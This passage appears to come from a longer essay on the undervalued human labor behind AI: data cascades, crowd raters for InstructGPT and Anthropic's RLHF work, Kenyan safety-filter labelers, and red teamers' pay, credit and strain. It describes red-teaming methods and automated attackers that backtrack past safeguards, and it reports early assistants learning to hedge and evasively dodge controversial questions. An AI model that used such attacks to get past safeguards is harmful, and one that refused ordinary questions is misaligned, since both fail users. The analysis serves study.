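In the models, people neglect necessary work if it earns them nothing. Sambasivan, Kapania and other researchers at Google looked for something like this in practice in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). They interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, the United States and countries in East and West Africa. The systems were for uses where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as detecting cancer, catching poachers and deciding on loans.

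The interviewers asked about data cascades, chains of problems that begin with bad data and grow worse as a project goes on. A mislabeled scan, for example, may go unnoticed until a model gives a doctor bad advice. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and about 45% two or more. Sambasivan and colleagues call data the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI".

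They traced the cascades to several causes, and one project could have more than one.

| Cause | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Physical conditions that the data did not allow for, such as a camera that moved | 55% |
| Too little knowledge of the field where the system would be used | 43% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32% |
| Poor documentation between organizations | 21% |

Conflicting rewards included the incentive to publish a new model rather than clean data. Rewards also conflicted when developers expected health workers or other local staff to collect data on top of their normal jobs, often for no extra pay. Those cases support the two-task model, since the staff's employers judged them on their other work. But they support low pay as an explanation just as well as lack of credit.

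The study's 92% figure, often the one people remember, measures how common bad-data problems are, whatever the cause. Only about a third of the practitioners had cascades that involved rewards. Wind can shift a camera and spoil images however much credit the project's workers get. The study also relied on practitioners' memories and had no comparison group of projects that gave data workers more credit. It shows that people in the field see rewards as part of the problem, but not how many cascades better rewards would prevent.

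The missing documentation is a problem of traceability, which a good private record would fix without giving anyone public credit.

### Who gets named

Merton's laureates described how credit worked from the top of the profession. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) studied whole research teams, including technicians and students as well as professors. The researchers used university payroll records, which show who worked on each grant, for nearly 10,000 teams and about 129,000 people. They matched these people to the papers and patents their teams produced.

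Only about one person in six was ever named as an author, roughly 21% of the men and 12% of the women. Men and women differed partly because women more often had junior jobs. After Ross and colleagues adjusted for differences such as job and field, women were still about 13% less likely than men to be named as authors on a given paper from their team, and about 58% less likely to be named on a patent.

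Payroll records can't show how much each person contributed, so the researchers also surveyed scientists. In the survey, 43% of the women and 38% of the men said that colleagues had left them off a paper they had contributed to. Respondents explained that others often didn't know about women's work, or knew about it and ignored it. Some people probably overestimate their own contributions, but that wouldn't easily explain why the payroll records and the survey show a similar pattern.

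This is strong evidence that author lists are a poor record of who did the work. It is only a first step toward showing how omissions affect reliability, because Ross and colleagues did not test whether papers with missing authors contain more mistakes, or whether people did worse work after their teams left them off.

### Ethics work and product launches

Companies also favor the work they measure. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development at technology companies. These companies organized their work around launches. An ethics worker who raised a problem late in development was asking a product team to delay the launch its managers would judge it on.

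The ethics workers also struggled to show that they had achieved anything. Product teams could report more users or more revenue, but harm that didn't happen has no obvious measure. Frequent reorganizations made things worse, because a worker who had spent months gaining a team's trust might have to start again with another. People who objected anyway took a personal risk, and Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for those from marginalized groups.

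The ethics workers' colleagues knew who they were, and their companies paid them to raise concerns, but the workers lacked influence over the launch. Naming them in a public report might have helped their careers, but the product team would still have had the same deadline and targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests changing the product team's rewards instead, for example by giving less weight to launching on time. The interviews don't show whether any company tried this, or how many harmful products launched because someone ignored a warning.

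### Jobs in AI safety

There is much less evidence about careers in AI safety. In early 2024 MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed some 30 people across the field about their hiring needs. Most wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and growing organizations also had trouble finding good managers.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued in a 2025 essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start organizations or support other people's work. He thinks this is partly why talented founders and managers go elsewhere, which slows the field's growth. His account is close to what Merton's theory predicts, with skilled people avoiding work that brings little recognition. But Kidd belongs to the group whose status he wants to raise, and the essay draws on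 his experience rather than a survey. It also concerns founders and managers, who are much more visible than data raters or the people who maintain test software.

Differences in pay make it harder to judge how much scientific credit affects where evaluators work. In 2025 the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. That is high for the civil service but well below what leading AI companies offer people with similar skills. An evaluator who leaves the institute for a company may want the money, a better-known employer or access to more powerful models. We can't determine the reason from advertised salaries, or learn anything from them about people who never applied. Nonprofit testing organizations compete for many of the same people, but there seems to be no public comparison of pay for the same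 job at all three kinds of employer.

There also seems to be no public data on whether testing and infrastructure work counts toward promotion at the leading laboratories. A laboratory could use its own records to compare engineers who joined at the same grade, checking how soon those who built evaluations and those who trained models were promoted, and how many of each group left. To learn whether its promotion practices affect how reliable its evaluations are, it would also have to count the faults later found in them and check whether faults became more common after experienced builders moved to other work.

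## Crowd workers and preference raters, 2005 to 2022

Amazon launched the website Mechanical Turk in 2005. Promotion and authorship meant little to the people who joined AI research through it. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes it as a marketplace where employers post small tasks, such as labeling the colors in a photo or rewriting a sentence, with a price for each. A worker could finish a task in a minute and never learn what it was for. Mechanical Turk pays some workers in gift cards instead of money, as Alexis Chávez reported for Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces.

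The best-known early product of this labor was ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's research group first released in 2009. The group collected pictures from search engines, showed them to Mechanical Turk workers with a definition of an object, and asked which pictures contained it. Several workers voted on each picture. Like Maskelyne's pairs of human computers, they could catch one another's careless mistakes, but not a mistake that most of them made, such as confusing two breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet won a yearly image recognition contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to switch to neural networks.

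ImageNet also let researchers use labels without dealing with the people who made them. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) criticizes textbooks for often skipping the question of where labels come from, and the field for expecting many papers to use a standard public dataset. R. Stuart Geiger and his colleagues examined papers on models trained to classify Twitter posts. They checked whether each paper reported who labeled the data, what training the labelers had, whether several people labeled the same items independently, and what crowd workers earned. The papers varied widely in how much they reported. When a paper doesn't identify its labelers, readers can't tell whether its labels are good. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), by Geiger, Cope and colleagues, extended the study to other fields.

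### Paying more for labels

In 2009, Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk to test whether paying workers more improved the quality of their work. Better-paid workers did more work, but they did it no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that workers used their pay to judge what the work was worth. Those who were paid more therefore valued the same work more highly, so the extra money did not motivate them to do it better.

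The form of payment affected the quality of work more than the size of the payment did. Workers on a quota, who earned money for completing a set amount of work, did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

This weakens low pay as an explanation for bad labels, but only for the kind of pay that Mason and Watts varied. They paid slightly more for short tasks, so their results can't tell us how well people label when they can't live on their wages and work late into the night to make up the difference.

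John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared social, financial and mixed incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the purely social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. Workers without a special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer. One tied pay to predicting what other workers would answer and the other penalized disagreement, so both reward a worker for giving the expected answer even when it is wrong.

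Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), offered randomly chosen workers a bonus for good work. The bonus improved quality on some tasks but not on others, and they concluded that it works only if more effort leads to a better answer. For example, a proofreader who looks longer will find more mistakes, but a rater who doesn't know whether a medical answer is true won't find out by rereading it. She might if the employer also paid for the time to look it up.

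An employer has to recognize good work before paying a bonus for it. An expert can settle most disagreements about photographs of dogs, but when two people prefer different answers to the same question, there may be no standard to check their preferences against.

### From preference labels to scores

A reward model learns from such preferences by giving each answer a score, *r*. The gap between two scores, *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B), predicts how often raters will prefer A to B:

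*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.20 gives 90%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

For each label, engineers calculate a loss, which is larger the less the model expected that label:

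loss = −ln *P*(preferred answer over rejected answer)

Suppose the model puts A one point ahead. If the rater also chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all labels as small as possible. When a share *q* of many raters prefer A, the average loss is smallest at

*d* = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

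Now suppose that 90% of careful judges prefer A, so the right gap is ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.20. The actual raters are hurried, and they flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels for A is then

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05, less than half of what it should be. The better answer still comes out ahead, and it would do so at any flip rate below 50%. An engineer who knew the flip rate could even undo the damage, because (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.90.

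A bias that raters share does more harm. Suppose no rater flips a label, but each unconsciously gives B three extra points because it is long and confident. The gap becomes 2.20 − 3 = −0.80, and only 31% of the labels favor A. This table shows the range that would contain A's share of the labels 95% of the time.

| Labels collected | 20% random flips | Shared taste for long answers |
|---|---|---|
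| 100 | 65–83% | 22–40% |
| 10,000 | 73–75% | 30–32% |
| Careful judges | 90% | 90% |

More labels make both estimates more precise, but the one in the right-hand column still picks the wrong winner. Raters usually label each pair only once, so a reward model has to learn from patterns across thousands of pairs. It can learn a preference for longer answers because that preference recurs across pairs, whereas randomly flipped labels form no pattern.

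Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal the problem either. Two careful judges would agree about this pair 82% of the time (0.90² + 0.10²). If the raters' bonus for length were five points instead of three, 94% of them would choose the worse answer, and two raters would agree 89% of the time. By this measure, the biased raters would look better than the careful judges. As with Bessel's astronomers, the bias shows up only in a comparison with people who don't share it.

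### The people who rated InstructGPT

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, which could continue a text fluently but often didn't do what the user wanted. Raters wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters later preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to those from GPT-3.

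About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data labor. It selected them with a screening test in four parts:

- They marked sensitive text, and OpenAI compared their marks with its researchers'.
- They ranked answers, and OpenAI again compared them with its researchers.
- They wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
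- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two parts and 6 out of 7 on the third, so the test favored people who thought like OpenAI's researchers.

The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, each contractor would pick the response most of the group preferred about 84% of the time (0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726), and about one label in six would be a minority view. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so nobody could tell which of those labels were minority views.

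OpenAI also hired a second group through the same two companies, without the screening test, to see whether InstructGPT pleased people who had not trained it. Members of this group agreed with one another slightly more often than members of the first, 77.3% of the time, and liked InstructGPT about as much. The screening therefore doesn't explain the agreement. But because both groups came through the same companies, they may have shared tastes that other users of the model didn't have.

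At least one habit the raters shared, rewarding hedged answers, probably came from OpenAI's instructions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility. Raters who followed that instruction conscientiously would have made the problem worse, and higher pay or more credit would not have prevented it.

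OpenAI credited the raters in the acknowledgments of its InstructGPT paper, thanking "our labelers, without whom this work would not have been possible" and listing 40 names, one of them twice. The raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. In an anonymous survey, 17 of 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, though about half of the team did not answer. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among the respondents.

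To understand what a particular label means, a reader needs the raters' instructions more than their names. Raters were told to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, so the same person could reasonably have ranked the same two answers in opposite ways.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

Anthropic published a similar project a month later. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk and others through Upwork. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so one busy worker's habits could show up in thousands of labels.

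Anthropic selected workers for how well they wrote, on the theory that interesting writers would also be good judges, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers later checked the workers' choices and agreed with them only about 63% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 73%, which measured agreement among raters. The workers were also judging long, open-ended conversations. Bai and colleagues found that workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so dismissing people for disagreeing would have removed some of the more ambitious workers.

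The reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained only on the workers' judgments. This would be expected if some of the workers' mistakes were random and canceled out.

Other mistakes did not cancel out. Workers often preferred replies with links to web pages that did not exist, even though Anthropic's longer instructions warned them that the model invented such links. Checking links takes time, and most of the labels came from Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a fee per task. Bai and colleagues noticed that this arrangement encouraged quick conversations and that it was easier to get very high quality work from hourly workers. They did not report whether hourly workers preferred fewer replies with dead links, which would have directly tested whether per-task pay contributed to the problem.

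The reward model also favored confident answers. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies to a user who asked how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted that it didn't know, and in the other it gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second much higher. It had trained only on text by other models, not on human writing like these replies, so the raters' preferences may not fully explain the result.

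Anthropic tried to pay all workers well above California's minimum wage and was in daily contact with its regular ones. When they reported that a slower model was reducing their earnings, it raised the rate. Despite the pay and contact, workers still rewarded responses that contained invented links. The acknowledgments name only colleagues and outside reviewers, and the instructions for provoking the model told workers that the project was confidential.

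By the end of 2022 Anthropic had found that its crowd workers shared another habit, rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explained that this had taught the company's earlier assistant to dodge controversial questions, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. Anthropic stopped using human labels for harmlessness. It wrote about ten principles, had a model compare pairs of replies according to them, and trained the reward model on the results, along with human labels for helpfulness.

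The written principles made one kind of judgment easier to inspect. Anyone can read ten principles, but tens of thousands of labels often stay private, and nobody could take them all in if they were public. The researchers chose the principles in what they called "a fairly ad hoc" way, and crowd workers, still anonymous, judged the finished models. For that comparison, Anthropic corrected the earlier bias by telling the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

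### Labeling violence for OpenAI in Nairobi

To build ChatGPT's safety filter, OpenAI needed examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, each labeled by category, so that a second model could learn to recognize such text. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen people did the labeling. Perrigo (2023) reported on the work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. According to Perrigo, OpenAI did not name its outsourcing companies, although its InstructGPT paper had named two of them.

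Workers and companies disagree about the conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Companies' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70. OpenAI: it set no targets |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Sama: individual and group sessions, available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its buildings, benefits and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

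All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse committed in front of a child, and called the work torture.

Sama canceled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun a separate project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work started. OpenAI replied that there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees said their managers gave another reason, an article TIME had just published about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labelers moved to other projects and lost a bonus of about $70 a month for explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One labeler told Perrigo that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

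Nobody has published error rates for these labels, so it isn't known whether the conditions made the filter worse, but the workload gives some reason to worry. A worker who labeled 250 passages a shift would have had just over two minutes for each, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. At Sama's figure of 70, she would have had nearly eight minutes. Commissions depended on speed as well as accuracy, though more senior staff checked the labels.

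One incident comes closer to a failure caused by invisibility. In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence, because it began with a rape but later became ambiguous about consent. The answer could have affected how she labeled similar stories, but a reader of the finished filter's results would never know that the question had come up. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

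## Red teamers since 2022

Red teamers have to get a model to produce harmful text, unlike the labelers in Nairobi, who sorted text that already existed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red-teaming effort at Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States and released a record of 38,961 attacks.

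The workers tried to make a model say something harmful. At each turn they chose between two replies, as in Anthropic's earlier project. They then rated each attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic assigned the models at random and did not tell workers which one they had.

Of the 324 workers, 307 came through Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The other 17 came through Upwork and earned $20 an hour. About 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, so the record mostly reflects what those 50 thought to try. Anthropic did not know what any of the workers knew about chemistry or weapons, so it was unclear whether a worker who rated an answer about explosives a success could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

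### What counts as a success

Anthropic had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attacks and rate them on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. For the attacker and the three reviewers together, it was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success and everything else as failure, and to 0.55 without the attacker, who may have graded her own work generously.

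If raters call 35% of attacks successful, roughly the share that the workers reported, two raters labeling at random at that rate would agree 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 then corresponds to agreement on about 77% of attacks, so two raters who read the transcripts would disagree on nearly one in four.

Researchers now often leave this judgment to software, but it remains unsettled. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five defined harm in their own terms and 23 didn't define it. Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers from two models. The share of attacks graded as successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model.

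The graders all agreed on 928 answers, but nearly all of those were plain failures. The 112 they disagreed about included 39 of the 48 answers that Wan, reading by hand, had judged successful. One grader rated the newer model clearly more vulnerable than the older one. Another rated the older one more vulnerable, though that difference could have been chance. Wan's own labels showed hardly any difference. The models were small and old, and Wan was the only human judge. Wan and colleagues admit that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because she cannot check it.

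### Experts, firms and contests

OpenAI relied on specialists to test GPT-4 and thanked them by name in the model's 2023 system card. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the experts came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Readers can use the names to look up each person's field, but not to find out how long they spent testing or what they found.

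More recent reports tend to give totals. SC Media, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reported that a public bug bounty, which paid outsiders for the faults they found, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal way around the safeguards, but two attacks each worked on one specific task. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were presumably very short or automated, and hours are probably a better guide to human effort.

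When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra, it reran the attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI reported in its account of the model's development that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages depend on how varied the attacks are, and therefore on the people or programs that devised them.

Companies are also recruiting more widely. In July 2026, Microsoft described an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts as a way to identify emerging risks (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). The security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October, with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work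 with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*) found many questions about the field's independence. An evaluator that needs a developer's next contract depends on the company whose models it tests, much as Industrial Bio-Test depended on Monsanto.

The usual arrangements differ as follows, with many exceptions:

| Red teamer | Pay | Credit | Freedom to publish |
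|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Fee per task, or hourly wage | Usually none | Little, if the task is confidential |
| Outside expert or firm | Fee, free use of models, or prestige | Sometimes named | Limited by contract |
| Employee | Salary | Inside the company, sometimes as an author | Needs the employer's consent |
| Contest entrant | Prize, for the winners | Public ranking or none | Depends on the rules |
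| Hobbyist | None | Reputation among other hobbyists | Free of any contract, but with some legal risk |

Hobbyists have the least support and need permission from the fewest people. They share methods in informal groups on social networks, which Gillespie and colleagues suggest can also help them cope with what they have seen. Public claims to have bypassed a model's safeguards are hard to judge without an agreed definition of success. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic disputed public allegations that someone had used a prompt to get past the model's safeguards.

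### Paying for faults

Some of Anthropic's crowd workers wrote their attacks from a single template, changing only a few words each time. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to how Mechanical Turk workers earn money. At $8.50 a set, a worker who finishes two sets an hour makes $17, while one who uses a template and finishes six makes $51. The worker using a template adds many more attacks to the dataset but may reveal only one fault in the model.

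Anthropic paid for attempts, whether or not they worked. Paying for successes discourages hopeless attempts, but it favors faults that are easy to find. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for any fault. If an obvious one takes five hours to find and a subtle one takes 50, the tester earns $100 an hour for the first kind and $10 for the second. An organizer can offer more for serious faults, or pay only the first person to report each one, which discourages duplicate reports but gives testers a reason to keep their methods from one another.

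The crowd's attacks had large gaps. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models were trained partly on code and could write it. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attack that was missing from the released data. The staff were salaried and named on the paper, but they also knew the models well, so we can't tell from this comparison whether pay, credit or knowledge made the difference. Anthropic had also kept its instructions to the crowd vague to encourage creativity, and it acknowledged that mentioning code might have helped.

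Testers may repeat themselves even when repetition earns them nothing extra. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that many employers and even prospective in-laws look down on. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, regardless of how many attacks succeeded. In 45 minutes of testing each, they together made 82 attempts to get chatbots to express this prejudice and judged 52 successful.

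Participants struggled at first, then kept using whatever had worked. One made eight attacks, five of which were variations on the same approach. They received a fixed fee and had no financial reason to repeat themselves, so piece rates can't be the whole explanation for repetitive testing. They also drew on their own experience of discrimination for ideas that outsiders might not have thought of. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders and no group paid per success.

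### The strain of the work

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming carries a risk that labeling does not, because the tester helps create the disturbing material. They reason by analogy with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and did not conduct their own study of red teamers. In one experiment they cite, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. Participants showed some stress even when they communicated with her only by text.

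The direct evidence is mixed. Most of the crowd workers who gave Anthropic feedback said they enjoyed the task. Kim and colleagues measured participants' distress before and after testing and found a large rise. Participants also thought afterward that other people valued their group less, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five whose reactions worried them. Yet participants' individual self-esteem held steady on average, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and in interviews they described a sense of purpose in protecting others. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which a platform might not do.

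Participants who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem. The finding is tentative because there were only 20 participants, but if it is right, the most committed testers have the most reason to quit. A company that doesn't track who leaves and why would notice only that its later tests found fewer faults.

Crowd workers may not know what they are agreeing to. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowd platforms, nine of whom had asked workers to provoke a model. Some wrote explicit warnings about hate speech or likely emotional reactions. Others put a few keywords in the description and considered that enough. One said their company had guidelines but nobody would face consequences for ignoring them.

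The designers disagreed about how warnings affect the data. Several feared that a warning would influence answers or drive people away. Another had noticed that workers who got too little warning wrote short, vague answers. None described a controlled comparison, which would be easy to run by showing the warning to a random half of the workers.

One platform asked for feedback only at the end of a task, so workers who found the material unbearable and left early never saw the form. One designer had stopped collecting feedback, believing workers exaggerated their complaints. In both cases the designer could easily mistake distress for laziness and keep using data from whoever was willing to stay. Overlooking workers' distress can thus directly harm the results, although Qian and colleagues did not measure how much it changed the data.

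### Findings that go unused

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, product managers and university researchers. Testing usually came after engineers had finished building the product, so any serious fault threatened the release.

Some managers preferred not to know about the flaws their testers could find. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Another team found that it could interfere with a weather prediction system and that the defenders could not repair the fault. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

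The testers' low rank and the company's interest in a quick release explain the pressure on them better than their anonymity does. Naming them in a report would not have helped much, since the managers knew who they were and what they had found. But secrecy made it easier to give in to that pressure. A customer who read that the product had passed red teaming could not have known that a manager had ended the test early.

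Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological help. One tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Ren and colleagues also report that managers gradually assigned the testing of AI-generated pornography to women. This rests mainly on the account of one of the two women in the study. She said that men had complained that the work affected their private lives, and that managers thought women were less likely to quit. Hans Pettersson had given a similar reason for having women count flashes in Vienna. If her account is typical, managers were choosing testers for their endurance, which is different from skill at finding faults.

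### Estimating the faults nobody found

A list of faults doesn't show how many remain. If two teams test the same model separately, the formula that Geiger and Werner used for missed flashes can provide an estimate. Suppose one team reports 40 faults and the other 30, with 12 in common:

*N* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on only a few matches. With eight matches, the estimated total would be 150 faults, and with 16 it would be 75.

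As with faint flashes, the estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same things. Red teamers often read the same papers, come from the same profession and try the same things first. One of the testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that knowing how the developers had trained a model led testers to look for faults along the same lines, and made them less creative. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and half are of a kind that both teams are good at finding:

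| | Faults | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 50 | 35 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Unfamiliar kind | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 18 |

The teams again report 40 and 30 faults, but now 18 appear in both reports. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67 faults. The teams have found 52 distinct faults, so they would conclude that about 15 remain, when the true number is 48. Another 100 faults in a language that nobody on either team speaks would not change their estimate.

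The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, or describe the same fault in different words, few of their findings will match, and they will overestimate how many faults remain. Weak agreement about what counts as a success can also inflate the estimate, as imagined flashes did.

The estimate requires comparing the lists, which confidentiality agreements often prevent teams at different companies from doing. These agreements also keep a team from learning that another team has already tried its best idea, or that no team has looked at some kind of harm. A bounty program that discards duplicate reports also loses information the estimate needs, because duplicates show which problems more than one person found.

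### The case for secrecy and automation

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If an attack is published, people can use it before the developer fixes the fault. A confidentiality agreement also lets a company show outsiders a model it has not released. Ganguli and colleagues recognized that someone could use Anthropic's data to train a more harmful model, but decided the benefit to other researchers was greater. They added that most organizations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, including the risk of embarrassment.

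The danger of misuse justifies hiding how an attack works, but not how many people tested the model, for how long, in which languages, or how many of the faults they found remain. Two companies could also send their lists to a trusted third party, which would report only the number of matches.

Secrecy limits research on red teaming too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on interviews with 22 practitioners, partly because companies seldom let researchers watch the work and academic teams usually keep theirs confidential until publication. The interviewers asked about datasets and papers that participants had already released, which helped participants remember accurately. Researchers can learn little this way about projects that never led to a publication.

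Automation could spare people some of the most unpleasant work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), researchers had one model write test questions for another. The tests uncovered offensive remarks about groups of people, leaks of private training data and harms that appeared only over the course of a conversation. An automated system can also repeat every known attack on each new version of a model.

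Anthropic's automated attacker for Fable 5 could continue for 400 turns and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. Few human testers would have the patience for this. SC Media reported that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Using the same attacker on both models makes the comparison fairer. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyberattacks.

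Red teamers themselves have been less enthusiastic. Of 15 whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones they had, which some called inaccurate. Those interviews predate the current generation of models, and the tools have probably improved since. An automated attacker could also serve as the second team in the formula, if it looks for different things than people do. If it were trained on earlier human attacks, it would search in some of the same ways, and the estimate would again be too low.

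The 2022 researchers called automation one tool "among many needed". Gillespie and colleagues worry that it will make the remaining human testers even less visible and draw money away from their care. Difficult cases may make up more of those testers' work, since software can handle the easy ones.

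## Expert contractors and AI graders since 2023

Data rating also became harder as models improved. In 2022 most crowd workers could tell which of two replies was more polite, but few could have said which of two answers about inheritance tax was correct. Dzieza (2026) wrote in The Verge and New York Magazine that training on such judgments produced chatbots that sounded clever but made too many mistakes to be very useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test code by running it. AI companies wanted similar tests for law, medicine and other fields, so they started paying professionals to write them.

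These tests are usually rubrics. Suppose a lawyer writes a request about a late insurance claim and decides what a good answer must do. It gets five points for noticing that the deadline has passed, three for citing the right statute and two for telling the client what to do next. A person or another model then checks each criterion:

score = points earned / points available

An answer that misses only the statute scores 7/10. During training, the developer can have a model attempt the request many times and reward the highest-scoring attempts.

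A rubric is easier to check than a preference label, because another expert can read it and object to a particular line. But mistakes in a rubric do more damage. A wrong preference label affects one comparison among thousands. If a lawyer writes a rubric that awards three points for citing a repealed statute, every answer that cites the current one instead loses those points.

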